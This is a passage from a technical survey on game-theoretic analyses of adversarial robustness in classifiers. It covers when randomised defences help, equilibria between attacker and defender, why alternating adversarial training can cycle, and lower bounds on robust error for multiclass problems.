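Other theorems seem to make randomising unnecessary. *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification* (Frank and Niles-Weed, 2022) restates a result by Pydi and Jog for two classes and free attacks. If the defender can use any measurable classifier, which in practice means any rule at all, and the data in each class have a probability density, then some deterministic classifier and some deterministic attack are best responses to each other. The "trivial" equilibrium is therefore not limited to Gaussians.

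The defender does not need to randomise in this game, for the following reason. Let p(x) be the probability that a randomised classifier answers +1 at x. The attacker moves a point with label +1 to the place within reach where p is lowest, and a point with label −1 to the place within reach where p is highest.

A deterministic classifier can answer +1 wherever p(x) is above a cut-off t. The same places are best for the attacker whatever t is. If t is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, an attack is as likely to succeed as it is against the randomised classifier. The randomised classifier's error rate under attack is therefore the average of the error rates for the different cut-offs, so at least one cut-off does at least as well.

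In the three-point example, half of the data have label −1 and sit at 0, and the rest have label +1 and sit at −1 and +1. With a fair coin between the two classifiers, p is 0 between −1/2 and 1/2 and is 1/2 outside that interval. A cut-off below 1/2 gives a classifier that answers +1 everywhere outside the interval, and the attacker can make it wrong on every point. A cut-off of 1/2 or more gives a constant classifier, which always answers −1 and is wrong on half of the data. The mixture's error rate is the average of these two rates, 75%. No defence can beat the constant classifier, because the attacker can move every point to 0 and make the classes indistinguishable. Randomising helped in this example only because the defender's list did not include a constant classifier.

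The argument depends on having two classes, because a single number p then describes the classifier's behaviour at each input. Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) observe in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* that much of the theory so far covers only this case.

*The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (2023) removes the requirement that the data have densities. Its proof uses a surrogate loss, a substitute for the count of errors that is easier to minimise. This surrogate is never lower than the count of errors, but for any fixed attack its lowest possible value equals the lowest possible error rate. Frank and Niles-Weed had already proved that surrogate losses of this kind have no duality gap. The classifier that minimises the surrogate under attack therefore has an error rate that lies between two equal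 bounds, so it also minimises errors under attack.

When the class distributions have no densities, the attacker may still need to randomise. Suppose half of the data is at 0 with label −1, a quarter is at −2 and a quarter at +2, both with label +1, and the budget is 1. The attacker can move the points at −2 to −1 and those at +2 to +1, and send the points at 0 to either place with equal probability. The two labels are then equally common in both places, so every classifier has an error rate of 50%. If the attacker sent all the points at 0 to the same place, the defender could reduce the error rate to 25%. Always predicting −1 is a best response to the random attack, so in this equilibrium only the attacker randomises.

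### When randomising still helps

A mixture can help if the defender cannot use the deterministic classifier that would replace it. *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) gives conditions under which a mixture outperforms the classifiers it is built from. A mixture beats the average of its members only if there are points where the attacker can fool several members separately but not all of them with the same perturbation. The points at 0 in the first three-point example are of this kind. To beat its best member as well, the mixture must gain more from such points than it loses by sometimes using weaker members.

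Meunier and colleagues tested a two-dimensional version of that example. Points labelled −1 formed a cluster around the origin, and points labelled +1 formed two clusters centred three units to its left and right. They generated ten linear classifiers at random and accepted only those with a training error below 40%, which ruled out classifiers that give every point the same label. The best mixture had a lower error rate under attack than the best single classifier whenever the budget was above 2.

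Gnecco Heredia and colleagues also describe which larger set of deterministic classifiers contains a suitable replacement, both for mixtures and for defences that add noise to the input or the parameters. For a mixture, the cut-off argument gives a weighted vote that outputs +1 if the members that output +1 have a combined probability above t. With two classes and the right cut-off, this vote does at least as well as the mixture against free attacks. Randomising can still save computing time, because a mixture runs only one member for each input and the vote runs them all.

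Randomising can also help the defender when attacks carry a penalty, even if the defender may use any classifier. An attacker who faces a known deterministic classifier incurs the penalty only for attacks that are certain to succeed. Against a mixture, the attacker incurs it before knowing which classifier the defender has drawn. The average over cut-offs can then be worse for the defender than the mixture, so the argument for replacing the mixture fails.

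The defender can gain little by randomising if the penalty λ for each attacked point is small. In Pydi and Jog's equilibrium, a deterministic classifier faces an attack and has error rate V. Adding the mass penalty can only reduce the attacker's payoff, so this classifier still limits it to V. The same attack still guarantees the attacker at least V − λ against every classifier and every mixture of classifiers. The defender can therefore gain at most λ by randomising, which is one percentage point if λ is 0.01.

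Pinot and colleagues left open whether their penalised game has an equilibrium when both sides randomise. Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, state a general result that answers this for defenders who can assign any probability to each label at each input. An optimal classifier and an optimal attack exist if the cost of moving a point is symmetric, is zero when the point stays put, cannot jump upwards in the limit, and prevents points from moving arbitrarily far at a finite cost. Both of Pinot and colleagues' penalties meet these conditions when combined with the budget, so both games have an exact equilibrium.

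Kim and Kwon also prove that the optimal attack is unique for certain smoother costs, such as the squared distance, if each class has a density and occupies a single connected region. With two classes, the optimal classifier is usually also unique wherever there are data.

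## Does it matter who moves first, and does adversarial training reach the equilibrium?

As in the two-by-two table, a defender in a zero-sum game with no duality gap loses nothing by moving first if it can announce the probabilities of its strategies while hiding which one it draws. The Stackelberg and Nash values are then equal.

If the defender must commit to a pure strategy, moving first gives it a higher worst-case error rate than moving second, unless some pure strategy is optimal even when mixed strategies are allowed.

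### What does it cost to reveal a defence?

Fenaux and colleagues measured this disadvantage for transferred attacks, which the attacker crafts on a substitute model. The defender chooses between an ordinary classifier and a "defended" one, built to resist attacks. The attacker doesn't know the exact classifier and must choose an ordinary or a defended substitute. The researchers ran nine attacks, using 18 models as substitutes and 163 others as targets, with ℓ∞ budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet.

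Attacks generally worked better when the substitute was the same kind of model as the target. On CIFAR-10, the average error rate of ordinary targets was 77.4% with ordinary substitutes and 26.8% with the defended one. For defended targets, the rate was 14.8% with ordinary substitutes and 21.3% with the defended one. An attacker therefore has reason to find out which kind of model the defender uses.

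This table gives the error rates, in per cent, for an attack called VNI-FGSM. They include mistakes that the models make without an attack.

| Attacker's substitute | CIFAR-10, ordinary target | CIFAR-10, defended target | ImageNet, ordinary target | ImageNet, defended target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 85.55 | 15.68 | 58.16 | 30.01 |
| Defended | 29.82 | 29.47 | 34.84 | 36.41 |

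On CIFAR-10, the defended target has the lower error rate against both substitutes. The defender should always use it, and the attacker should always use a defended substitute. These choices form a pure-strategy equilibrium with an error rate of 29.47%, so the defender can reveal its choice without raising its error rate.

On ImageNet, an ordinary target model does better than a defended one against attacks crafted on a defended substitute. Ordinary models make fewer errors without an attack (24.2% versus 28.3%), and these attacks raise their error rate relatively little. The defender therefore does best to use an ordinary model 21.53% of the time. The error rate depends on the rules as follows.

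| Rule | Error rate on ImageNet |
| --- | --- |
| The attacker reveals its substitute first | 34.84% |
| Both sides choose simultaneously and may randomise | 36.07% |
| The defender announces its probabilities but hides the draw | 36.07% |
| The defender reveals which kind of model it will always use | 36.41% |
| The defender uses the 21.53% mixture and the attacker sees each draw | 41.09% |

Fenaux and colleagues report the 36.07% and 36.41% figures, and the other rows follow from the same payoffs. They describe the 0.34-point difference as a loss due to transparency. But their Stackelberg defender can commit only to a pure strategy, and a defender who could publish the probabilities of a mixed strategy would lose no accuracy. The defender loses accuracy by giving up the mixed strategy or by letting the attacker see the draw.

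They repeated the comparison for all nine attacks on both datasets. The Nash and Stackelberg values differed in 11 of the 18 cases, by 0.05 to 1.04 points on CIFAR-10 and by 0.02 to 0.64 points on ImageNet. When the attacker could also choose among the nine attacks, the values were still the same on CIFAR-10 and differed by 0.18 points on ImageNet.

Fenaux and colleagues give no margins of error for these differences, so the smallest are hard to interpret. The choice of substitute can also affect whether the game's two values coincide. The CIFAR-10 table uses a defended substitute of median robustness. With the least robust of their three, VNI-FGSM produces an error rate of 22.28% on ordinary targets and 22.61% on defended ones. In that case the defender should mix, and the game's two values differ by about 0.03 points.

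Secrecy could help the defender much more against an attacker who guesses badly. Against defended CIFAR-10 models, the best attack using an ordinary substitute produces an error rate of 16.89%, compared with 29.47% for the best attack using a defended substitute. The equilibrium calculation leaves out this advantage because it assumes the attacker already knows the defender's probabilities.

Revealing the whole classifier would also reduce accuracy much more than revealing whether it has a defence. At the CIFAR-10 equilibrium, the defended models keep 70.53% accuracy, about 17 percentage points above the average for Bunzel's classifiers under direct attack with the same budget. This gap is only a rough guide because the two sets of models are different.

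### Why can adversarial training go round in circles?

Adversarial training alternates between attacking the current classifier and training it on the attacked inputs. If the attacker and the classifier each finish their step before the other moves, they alternate best responses. In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) proved that this process may never settle, even for a linear classifier with two classes.

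Their classifier has the score w·x, and the attacker has an ℓ∞ budget of ε. The payoff to the attacker is the average hinge loss plus a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖₂² on large weights, and the defender's payoff is the negative of this. They make two assumptions about the data:

- The average value of feature i is μᵢ for label +1 and −μᵢ for label −1.
- Once the label is known, the features are independent of one another.

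The features can otherwise have any distribution. Balcan and colleagues call a feature "non-robust" if |μᵢ| is at most ε, because the attacker can then shift the feature's average to or past zero. As with the linear scores above, the best attack subtracts yε from every feature with a positive weight and adds yε to every feature with a negative weight.

Suppose each point has a single feature equal to 0.1y, the attacker's budget is 0.2, and λ = 0.1. The attacker can change the feature to m·y for any m from −0.1 to 0.3. The defender's loss at weight w is then max(0, 1 − mw) + 0.05w², which is lowest at w = 10m. Training without an attack gives w = 1, and the players then reply to each other as follows.

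| Current weight | Feature after the best attack | Defender's next weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −0.1y | −1 |
| −1 | 0.3y | 3 |
| 3 | −0.1y | −1 |

The attack first reverses the feature's relation to the label, so the defender makes the weight negative. The attacker then does best by pushing the feature the other way, which makes it 0.3y, so the defender makes the weight positive again. From then on the weight alternates between −1 and 3. Each of these classifiers correctly classifies every input it was just trained on but misclassifies every input under the next attack.

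The defender can start this cycle by reversing the sign of a weight, which also reverses the best attack. This cannot happen in Pal and Vidal's game, because their defender's shift leaves the weights unchanged.

Balcan and colleagues prove that the weight on a non-robust feature cannot keep the same nonzero sign for two rounds in a row. This alone does not rule out convergence, because the weights could shrink to zero. They therefore study data with one feature that equals the correct label with probability p and many weak features with small positive means. If the budget is more than twice the mean of each weak feature, the variances are bounded, and both the number of weak features and λ are large enough, the weak features keep a substantial share of the weight and training never converges.

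### What does the equilibrium classifier do?

In the one-feature example, the equilibrium attacker subtracts 0.1y instead of the full 0.2y. The feature becomes 0 for both classes, so the defender gives it no weight. Every attack then has the same effect, so the attacker has no reason to change either.

The pair is an equilibrium only with this particular attack, which gives the defender no reason to start using the feature. If the attacker instead left the feature at 0.1y, it would do just as well against a weight of zero, but the defender would then prefer a weight of 1.

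Balcan and colleagues construct an equilibrium for the general game in the same way. In their equilibrium, the attacker uses the full budget against the robust features and shifts the average of every non-robust feature to zero. They prove that all equilibria have the same classifier, which gives no weight to non-robust features. On average, a weight wᵢ on such a feature raises the correct label's score by at most |wᵢ||μᵢ|, while the attacker can lower it by |wᵢ|ε, which is at least as much. The feature therefore gives the defender no gain to offset the penalty on its weight.

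The theorem concerns hinge loss, and the classifier with the lowest hinge loss may not have the highest robust accuracy. Suppose a feature equals 2y with probability 0.55 and −2y otherwise, and the attacker's budget is 0.2. The feature's average is 0.2y, so it counts as non-robust and gets no weight. But the attacker cannot change its sign, so a classifier that used only this feature would be right 55% of the time under any attack. Such differences between loss and accuracy are one reason some researchers argue that training should not be a zero-sum game.

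### How to avoid the cycle

The defender can avoid the cycle by taking the attacker's reply into account before choosing its weights. For a linear score, Balcan and colleagues put the formula for the best attack into the loss and minimise the average of

max(0, 1 − y(w·x) + ε‖w‖₁) + (λ/2)‖w‖₂².

They call this Optimal Adversarial Training. It is the convex problem from the early linear games, with the ℓ∞ attacker's dual norm and a penalty. In the one-feature example, the loss is 1 + 0.1w + 0.05w² for positive weights and 1 + 0.3|w| + 0.05w² for negative ones. Its minimum is 1, at w = 0. At the two weights in the cycle, −1 and 3, the loss is 1.35 and 1.75.

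In adversarial training, the defender is a Stackelberg leader, choosing a classifier while anticipating the attacker's response. In the alternating version, the defender instead trains against the last attack as if it were fixed. Because this game has a pure equilibrium, the defender does no worse by moving first, and training as the leader finds the equilibrium classifier.

Balcan and colleagues compared alternating training with Optimal Adversarial Training on artificial data with 2,000 weak features, each with a mean of 0.01y, and one strong feature that matched the label 70% of the time. The attack budget was 0.02. Alternating training produced a classifier with 100% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. Optimal Adversarial Training produced 70% for both, as expected from a classifier that relies on the strong feature. With their λ of 0.01, the data do not meet the conditions of their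 non-convergence theorem, so alternating training can also fail in cases the theorem does not cover.

They also trained linear classifiers to separate 0s from 1s in MNIST, with a budget of 64/255 and five gradient steps after each attack. After ten rounds, robust accuracy was about 80% for Optimal Adversarial Training and 20% for alternating training. The weights changed almost three times as much from round to round under alternating training. At a budget of 96/255, the two methods reached about 50% and 0%, respectively, and at 128/255 both had 0%.

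The difference nearly disappeared when the defender took only one gradient step after each attack. The robust accuracy of alternating training was about 10 points lower with two steps and almost 20 points lower with three. Danskin's theorem explains why a single step works. If the worst attack is unique, the gradient of the loss under that fixed attack equals the gradient of the worst-case loss, so one step moves the classifier in the same direction as Optimal Adversarial Training would. Further steps still use the attack chosen for the classifier before it changed.

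In the one-feature example, if the attack is updated before each gradient step of size 0.1, the weight falls from 1 towards 0. It then stays between about −0.01 and 0.03, whereas complete best responses make it jump between −1 and 3. The small oscillation remains because the best attack changes direction when the weight crosses zero, and it disappears if the step size gradually shrinks to zero. Adversarial training of neural networks commonly updates the attack for every batch, so the cycle of complete best responses describes it poorly.

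### When do gradient steps converge for a linear classifier?

Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, study gradient descent on the worst-case logistic loss of a linear classifier. They show that if some linear classifier labels every training point correctly under every permitted attack, the direction of the weights converges, for any constant step size, to the one with the largest worst-case margin. This margin is the smallest value of y(w·x) over all training points and permitted attacks, with w scaled to length 1. An earlier proof by Li and colleagues required steps that were exponentially small in the square root of the number of features. For images with 784 pixels, the step might have to be smaller than a trillionth, depending on the constants.

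Convergence can be extremely slow. The error in the direction shrinks in proportion to ln ln t / ln t, where t is the number of steps, and Feng and Paudice give a dataset for which no faster rate is possible. This ratio is about 0.19 after a million steps and 0.12 after a trillion. They also prove that for any attack budget and any number of steps, there is a dataset on which the loss is still a fixed amount above its lowest possible value. The loss can also keep rising at some steps no matter how long training runs, whereas in ordinary training it eventually falls at every step.

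The theorem doesn't apply to the cycling example, where no classifier withstands every attack. The worst-case hinge loss is still convex there, so standard results guarantee convergence if the steps shrink at a suitable rate.

Training on one random example at a time adds another difficulty. Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ₂-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, derives equations that predict the course of such training when the data have many features. For linear regression under an ℓ2 attack, with inputs from a single Gaussian distribution, no constant step size guarantees steady progress towards the best weights. Ordinary regression has such a step size if the labels contain no noise, because every example then has zero error at the solution and stops affecting the weights. Under attack, each example still has some error, so it keeps changing the weights. This result is for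 regression rather than classification, and it doesn't imply that training must diverge.

### What is known about neural networks?

A network's worst-case loss is generally not convex in its weights, and finding the worst attack is usually hard too. PGD may miss it, and then Danskin's theorem no longer guarantees that the gradient is correct. Even an exact minimiser of the worst-case loss might not be part of a pure equilibrium, because the game for a single network can have a duality gap.

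No efficient method can solve every problem of this kind. In *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries*, Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026) consider smooth games in which each player chooses d numbers between 0 and 1. They ask only for an approximate stationary point, where the gradients indicate that neither player can gain much from a small change. Any method that always finds one must evaluate the payoff or its gradient a number of times that grows exponentially with d. For smooth minimisation with one player, about 1/η² evaluations are enough, where η is the permitted error.

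Bernasconi and colleagues mention robustness to attacks as an application, but their proof relies on specially constructed payoff functions. Real networks may be easier. To prove that training converges for them, researchers have to identify some structure that rules out the hard cases.

*Solving Neural Min-Max Games* (Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2025) proves a convergence result for games in which each player controls the weights of a network with one hidden layer. The payoff is strongly convex in one network's outputs and strongly concave in the other's, although it is neither in the weights. If the networks are wide enough and start from suitable random weights, alternating gradient steps converge to a Nash equilibrium with high probability. The proof uses a condition under which a player's gradient can be small only when that player is close to its best response. Under this condition,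 stationary points, equilibria and solutions to the leader's problem coincide. The networks' width ensures that the condition holds throughout training.

The required width grows roughly as n³/d for n training examples with d features. For the 8,000 MNIST images in Balcan and colleagues' test, this is about 650 million hidden units, ignoring constant factors. The theorem also doesn't cover the usual form of adversarial training, where the attacker chooses a perturbation for each image and the perturbation passes through the classifier. In Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis's game, the attacker has its own network, and the payoff combines the two networks' outputs only after each has processed its own data.

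Results on ordinary adversarial training of networks are mainly experimental. Feng and Paudice measured sharpness, the greatest curvature of the training loss as the weights change, with the attacked inputs held fixed. In non-adversarial training with a constant step size s, sharpness typically rises to about 2/s and stays near it. In adversarial training it rose at first, then oscillated and gradually fell well below that level. They saw this pattern across several architectures, datasets and attacks, and a simplified model of the game reproduced it. Low sharpness suggests a flatter region of the loss, but a network in such a region can still be far from an equilibrium.

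## What changes with three or more classes?

Pal and Vidal's theorem requires two classes as well as a flat boundary. With a third class, an attacker may be able to push a point across a second boundary. A shift that moves the point away from one boundary may still leave it close enough to the other for an attack to succeed, so the best direction of attack depends on the shift.

### A linear classifier with no pure equilibrium

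A classifier with several classes usually scores each class and outputs the one with the highest score. Suppose an input has two entries, x₁ and x₂, and the scores are 0 for class 1, −x₁ for class 2 and −x₂ for class 3. All three scores are linear. The classifier outputs class 1 when both entries are positive, so class 1 occupies a quarter of the plane. It has a flat boundary with class 2 along x₁ = 0, another with class 3 along x₂ = 0, and a corner where the two boundaries meet.

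Suppose all the data sit at (0.2, 0.21) with the label class 1, and both players have an ℓ2 budget of 1. To be safe from every attack, the point must end up at least 1 away from both boundaries. The defender would have to add at least 0.8 to the first entry and 0.79 to the second, but that shift has length about 1.12, which exceeds the budget. Every permitted shift therefore leaves at least one boundary within the attacker's reach. But the defender can undo any fixed attack a by adding −a. Whichever player is losing can win by changing strategy, so the game has no equilibrium in pure strategies.

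The robust set of this point is empty, which cannot happen with two classes. The theorem also holds for three or more classes if only one flat boundary lies within 2ε of each data point, because only two classes are then relevant at that point.

Applying the two-class method to the nearest boundary alone gives the wrong answer. That boundary is x₁ = 0, at a distance of 0.2, so Lemma 1 would imply that any shift with a first entry of at least 0.8 is safe. One such shift, (1, 0), moves the point to (1.2, 0.21). An attacker who then adds (0, −1) moves it to (1.2, −0.79), where the classifier outputs class 3. A defender who tested the shift only against FGM would miss this, because FGM targets the boundary nearest the original point and adds (−1, 0), which returns the point to (0.2, 0.21) with its label unchanged.

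Randomising gives this game a value. The defender can toss a fair coin between the shifts (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), which move the point to (1, 0.81) or (0.8, 1.01). If ties count as safe, the attacker can beat the first shift only by lowering the second entry by more than 0.81, and the second shift only by lowering the first entry by more than 0.8. Doing both would take an attack of length 1.14, which is over the limit, so every permitted attack fails at least half the time. The attacker can toss a fair coin between (−1, 0) and (0, −1). No shift permitted to the defender withstands both, so the attack succeeds at least half the time. The value is therefore a robust accuracy of 50%. The defender must keep its shift secret, because an attacker who learns it always wins, whereas with two classes the defender could announce its shift without losing anything.

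### When a deterministic classifier does worse than a random one

The defender in that example could only shift the input. A third class also matters when the defender may use any classifier. With two classes and free attacks, some deterministic classifier does as well as any randomised one, but this is no longer true with three classes.

Suppose three equally common classes have one data point each, and the points form an equilateral triangle with sides 1.9ε long. The attacker can move each point anywhere within a circle of radius ε around it. Any two circles overlap, because their centres are less than 2ε apart. But no point lies in all three, because the centre of the triangle is about 1.1ε from each corner.

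A deterministic classifier protects a point only if it gives the right label everywhere in that point's circle. It cannot protect two points, because it would have to give two labels where their circles overlap. It can therefore protect only one point, so its best robust accuracy is 1/3.

A randomised classifier can do better. Wherever two circles overlap, it outputs each of their two labels with probability 1/2, and elsewhere in a circle it outputs that circle's label. The attacker can then make it wrong at most half the time, so its robust accuracy is 1/2. No classifier can beat that, because the attacker can move each point at random into one of its circle's two overlaps, so that each overlap contains two classes in equal numbers.

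The advantage of randomising exists only for a narrow range of distances.

| Side of the triangle | Circles | Best deterministic classifier | Best randomised classifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More than 2ε | No overlap | 100% | 100% |
| Between 1.73ε and 2ε | Overlap in pairs only | 33.3% | 50% |
| Less than 1.73ε | All three share a point | 33.3% | 33.3% |

In the last row, the attacker can move all three points to the same place, where a classifier can do no better than guess. The 50% in the middle row also depends on hiding the draw from the attacker. If the attacker can see it, the guarantee returns to 1/3.

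The example comes from *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023), which also solves the case where the classes are not equally common. If the circles overlap only in pairs, the best robust accuracy is 1/2 or the share of the largest class, whichever is higher. (The paper prints this formula as the loss, but it is the accuracy.) With shares of 40%, 30% and 30%, randomising raises the guaranteed accuracy from 40% to 50%. With shares of 60%, 20% and 20%, always answering with the largest class is optimal.

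A conflict graph shows why two classes are different. Each data point is a dot, and two dots are joined if they have different labels and the attacker can move both to the same place. A deterministic classifier can protect a set of points only if no two of them are joined. In the triangle, it can protect only one of the three points, while a randomised classifier can protect each point half of the time, an average of one and a half points.

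With two classes, every line joins a point labelled +1 to a point labelled −1. This makes the graph bipartite, so it cannot contain a triangle or any other loop with an odd number of sides. By a standard theorem about bipartite graphs, protecting points part of the time never achieves a higher total than fully protecting some and giving up the rest.

### Calculating the best possible defence

Dai and colleagues use conflicts to calculate the best robust accuracy for any finite dataset. Let p be a data point's share of the data and q the probability that the classifier labels it correctly under the worst attack. Suppose the attacker can move several points with different labels to the same place. The probabilities that the classifier assigns to their labels there add up to at most 1, so the values of q for these points also add up to at most 1. Dai and colleagues prove that these are the only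 restrictions. The best robust accuracy is therefore the largest value of

p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + pₙqₙ,

where no q is negative and the values of q add up to at most 1 in every group of points that can meet. This is a linear programme. In the triangle with paired overlaps, the restrictions are q₁ + q₂ ≤ 1, q₁ + q₃ ≤ 1 and q₂ + q₃ ≤ 1, and the best solution sets every q to 1/2. If all three circles share a point, the restriction becomes q₁ + q₂ + q₃ ≤ 1, and the best accuracy falls to 1/3.

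Every linear programme has a dual, a second problem with the same optimal value, and here the dual gives the attacker's strategy. It assigns a weight to each group so that the weights of the groups containing a point add up to at least that point's share of the data. The attacker chooses which group each point joins at random, using these weights as the odds. In the triangle, each pair gets a weight of 1/6, and their total, 1/2, is the robust accuracy.

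*The Multimarginal Optimal Transport Formulation of Adversarial Multiclass Classification* (García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim, 2022) analyses the same game using optimal transport, the theory of how to move one distribution of mass onto another with the smallest total penalty for the moves. "Multimarginal" means that the problem involves more than two distributions, here one for each class. For a fixed attack, the best classifier picks the most common class at each place, so its accuracy is found by adding up the mass of the most common class at each place. The attacker tries to make this sum as small as possible by moving the classes onto one another, while also taking the penalty for the moves into account.

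They prove that the game has no duality gap and that solving the transport problem yields both an optimal classifier and an optimal attack. Their theorem covers both finite datasets and continuous data distributions, and it allows attacks limited by a fixed budget or by a cost that rises with distance. Meunier and colleagues had already proved that the gap is zero for mixtures of classifiers. The transport problem adds a way to find both strategies when the defender may use any classifier.

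With K classes, an optimal attack never needs to group more than K points together, but the largest possible group is not always the best. Suppose the attacker can bring together three points from different classes, and can also pair each one with a partner from another class that the other two cannot reach. If the attacker groups the first three, the classifier can get one of them and all three partners right, which is four points out of six. If the attacker pairs each point with its partner instead, the classifier can get only three right.

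The difficulty is the number of possible groups. With 50 images in each of four classes, there are up to 51⁴ groups, or about 6.8 million. CIFAR-10 has ten classes with 5,000 training images each, so there could be about 10³⁷. García Trillos and colleagues warn that standard algorithms for multimarginal transport may become too slow with more than four classes.

Dai and colleagues therefore also solve the problem using only groups of at most m points. Leaving out the restrictions from larger groups can only raise the calculated accuracy, so the result is a lower limit on the error rate. It is also the exact answer to a game that is easier for the classifier, in which the attacker must give it a list of m labels that includes the correct one.

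Setting every q to 1/m satisfies all the remaining restrictions, so this limit on the error rate can never exceed 1 − 1/m, which is 50% for pairs and 67% for groups of three. An attacker who can completely confuse ten equally common classes causes an error rate of 90%. The shortcut should therefore work best at small budgets, when few large groups can meet. Dai and colleagues found that it came close to the exact value at the budgets used in practice. They confirmed this with an upper limit on the optimal error rate, based on a theorem about how many points one can always choose from a graph with no two joined. Solving a separate two-class problem for each pair of classes and combining the answers gave a much looser limit.

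### What the limits say about trained classifiers

Dai and colleagues also compared adversarially trained networks with the optimum, and found a much larger gap with several classes than earlier work had found with two. Part of this gap may be impossible to close, because a network has to learn a rule that also works on images it has not seen. The optimal classifier only has to protect a known, finite list of images, so it can use a rule that would be useless on new ones.

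Most networks train on cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) extends the calculation to this loss and several others. With a fixed budget, the restrictions on q stay the same, but the defender minimises the average of −ln q. The paper also uses a family of losses with a parameter α that runs from the error rate at α = 0 to cross-entropy at α = 1. Its formulas give the following values for the lowest loss any classifier can guarantee when the classes are equally common.

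| Situation | Error rate (α = 0) | α = 0.75 | Cross-entropy (α = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Triangle with paired overlaps | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Three classes, complete confusion | 0.67 | 0.96 | 1.10 |
| Four classes, complete confusion | 0.75 | 1.17 | 1.39 |

The lowest error rate is also a lower limit on cross-entropy, but a weak one. In the triangle, a network with a worst-case cross-entropy of 0.75 is 0.25 above this limit but only 0.06 above the lowest possible value.

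García Trillos and García Trillos tested the method on three classes of 20 artificial points each. The losses rose with the budget until they reached the values for complete confusion. They then tested it on 50 images of each of the handwritten digits 1, 4, 7 and 9. Allowing groups of three classes instead of two made little difference at small budgets. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the limits rose in steps because many pairs of images are about the same distance apart. At large ℓ∞ budgets, their solver did not finish the cross-entropy calculation in the allotted number of steps, but the solution for a smaller α still gives a valid limit, which is better than the one from the error rate.

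The result is based on only 200 images, so it may not generalise to handwritten digits. On average, the optimal loss calculated on a random sample is no higher than the true optimum, because the classifier can fit chance features of the sample. A larger sample also contains more pairs of similar images with different labels, and so more conflicts.

Kim and Kwon study how much the calculated value varies from one random sample to another. They prove that for large samples it follows a normal distribution around its average if the dual problem has a unique solution. They prove uniqueness only for two classes, so with three or more, researchers have to assume it to calculate a margin of error. A second theorem centres the distribution on the true value instead, but it applies to a smoothed version of the problem and has the same uniqueness condition.

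These theorems also assume that costs vary regularly with distance, which is not true of a fixed budget. Kim and Kwon illustrate the problem with three points that the attacker can only just bring together at (0, 0). If one point is moved even slightly further away, the attacker can no longer bring it together with either of the others, but can still bring those two together. If the three classes are equally common, the best robust accuracy then jumps from 1/3 to 2/3.

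### Should both players use the same loss?

Researchers train on cross-entropy because the number of errors changes in jumps, so gradient methods can't minimise it directly. In standard adversarial training, the defender chooses the network to minimise cross-entropy and the attacker chooses the perturbation to maximise it. In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) object that the attacker aims to cause an error, and that the perturbation with the highest cross-entropy may not cause one.

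Suppose class 1 is correct and the attacker can choose between two perturbations. With the first, the classifier gives the three classes probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30. With the second, it gives them 0.45, 0.55 and 0.

| Probabilities | Cross-entropy | Prediction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) | 0.92 | Class 1, correct |
| (0.45, 0.55, 0) | 0.80 | Class 2, wrong |

With three or more classes, an attacker who maximises cross-entropy can choose a perturbation that fails when another would have succeeded. This happens because cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct class, while an error depends on whether some other class has a higher probability.

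With two classes, a higher loss always means a worse margin between them, because if the correct class has probability p, the other has 1 − p. With K classes, the prediction is certainly right if p is above 1/2 and certainly wrong if p is below 1/K. Between those values, it depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. The loss therefore does not determine whether the prediction is right when the cross-entropy is between 0.69 and 1.10 with three classes, or between 0.69 and 2.30 with ten.

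Robey and colleagues show that the problem can arise even when the scores are linear. In their example, the three class scores are −x₂, −x₁ and x₁, the point (0, −1) belongs to class 1, and the attacker has an ℓ2 budget of 0.8. The attack with the highest cross-entropy moves the point up to (0, −0.2). This brings it closer to both wrong classes and raises the loss to 0.97, but the prediction is still class 1. Moving the point diagonally to about (0.57, −0.43) gives a lower loss of 0.92 but changes the prediction to class 3.

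Their remedy is to attack each wrong class separately. For each wrong class j, the attacker finds the perturbation that maximises the score of j minus the score of the correct class, then uses the one with the largest difference. The classifier makes an error if that difference is positive; otherwise, no permitted perturbation can cause one. With linear scores, the attacker can solve each of these K − 1 problems exactly by using the full perturbation budget to move straight towards the boundary with class j, as FGM does with two classes. With a neural network, gradient steps may miss the maximum, so a failed attack no longer proves that every permitted perturbation would fail.

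The defender still minimises cross-entropy, but on the inputs that this attacker produces. The players now have different payoffs, so the game is not zero-sum. They still have opposite interests, unlike the senders and filter owners in Brückner and colleagues' game. Robey and colleagues start from the zero-sum game over errors and object to giving both players the same substitute for an error.

Robey and colleagues go too far in claiming that replacing classification error with cross-entropy voids all guarantees of robustness. Whenever a classifier makes an error, its cross-entropy is at least ln 2, or 0.69. If the attacker finds the highest cross-entropy for every input, the share of inputs on which any attack could succeed is at most the average of these maximum values divided by 0.69. An average of 0.07 would guarantee a robust accuracy of at least about 90%. Standard adversarial training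 minimises an upper bound on the error rate, although the bound can be loose. Training on the inputs from Robey and colleagues' attack gives a tighter bound, as long as the attack finds the true maximum. Their objection is stronger against testing, where an attack that maximises cross-entropy can miss errors and make a classifier look more robust than it is.

They call their attack BETA, for "best targeted attack", and used it to train networks on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The table compares these networks with ones trained using three established methods: PGD, TRADES and MART. Robust accuracy is measured against APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. The "best" network is the one that did best on separate validation images during training, and the "last" is the one at the end of training.

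| Training method | Clean accuracy, best | Robust accuracy, best | Robust accuracy, last |
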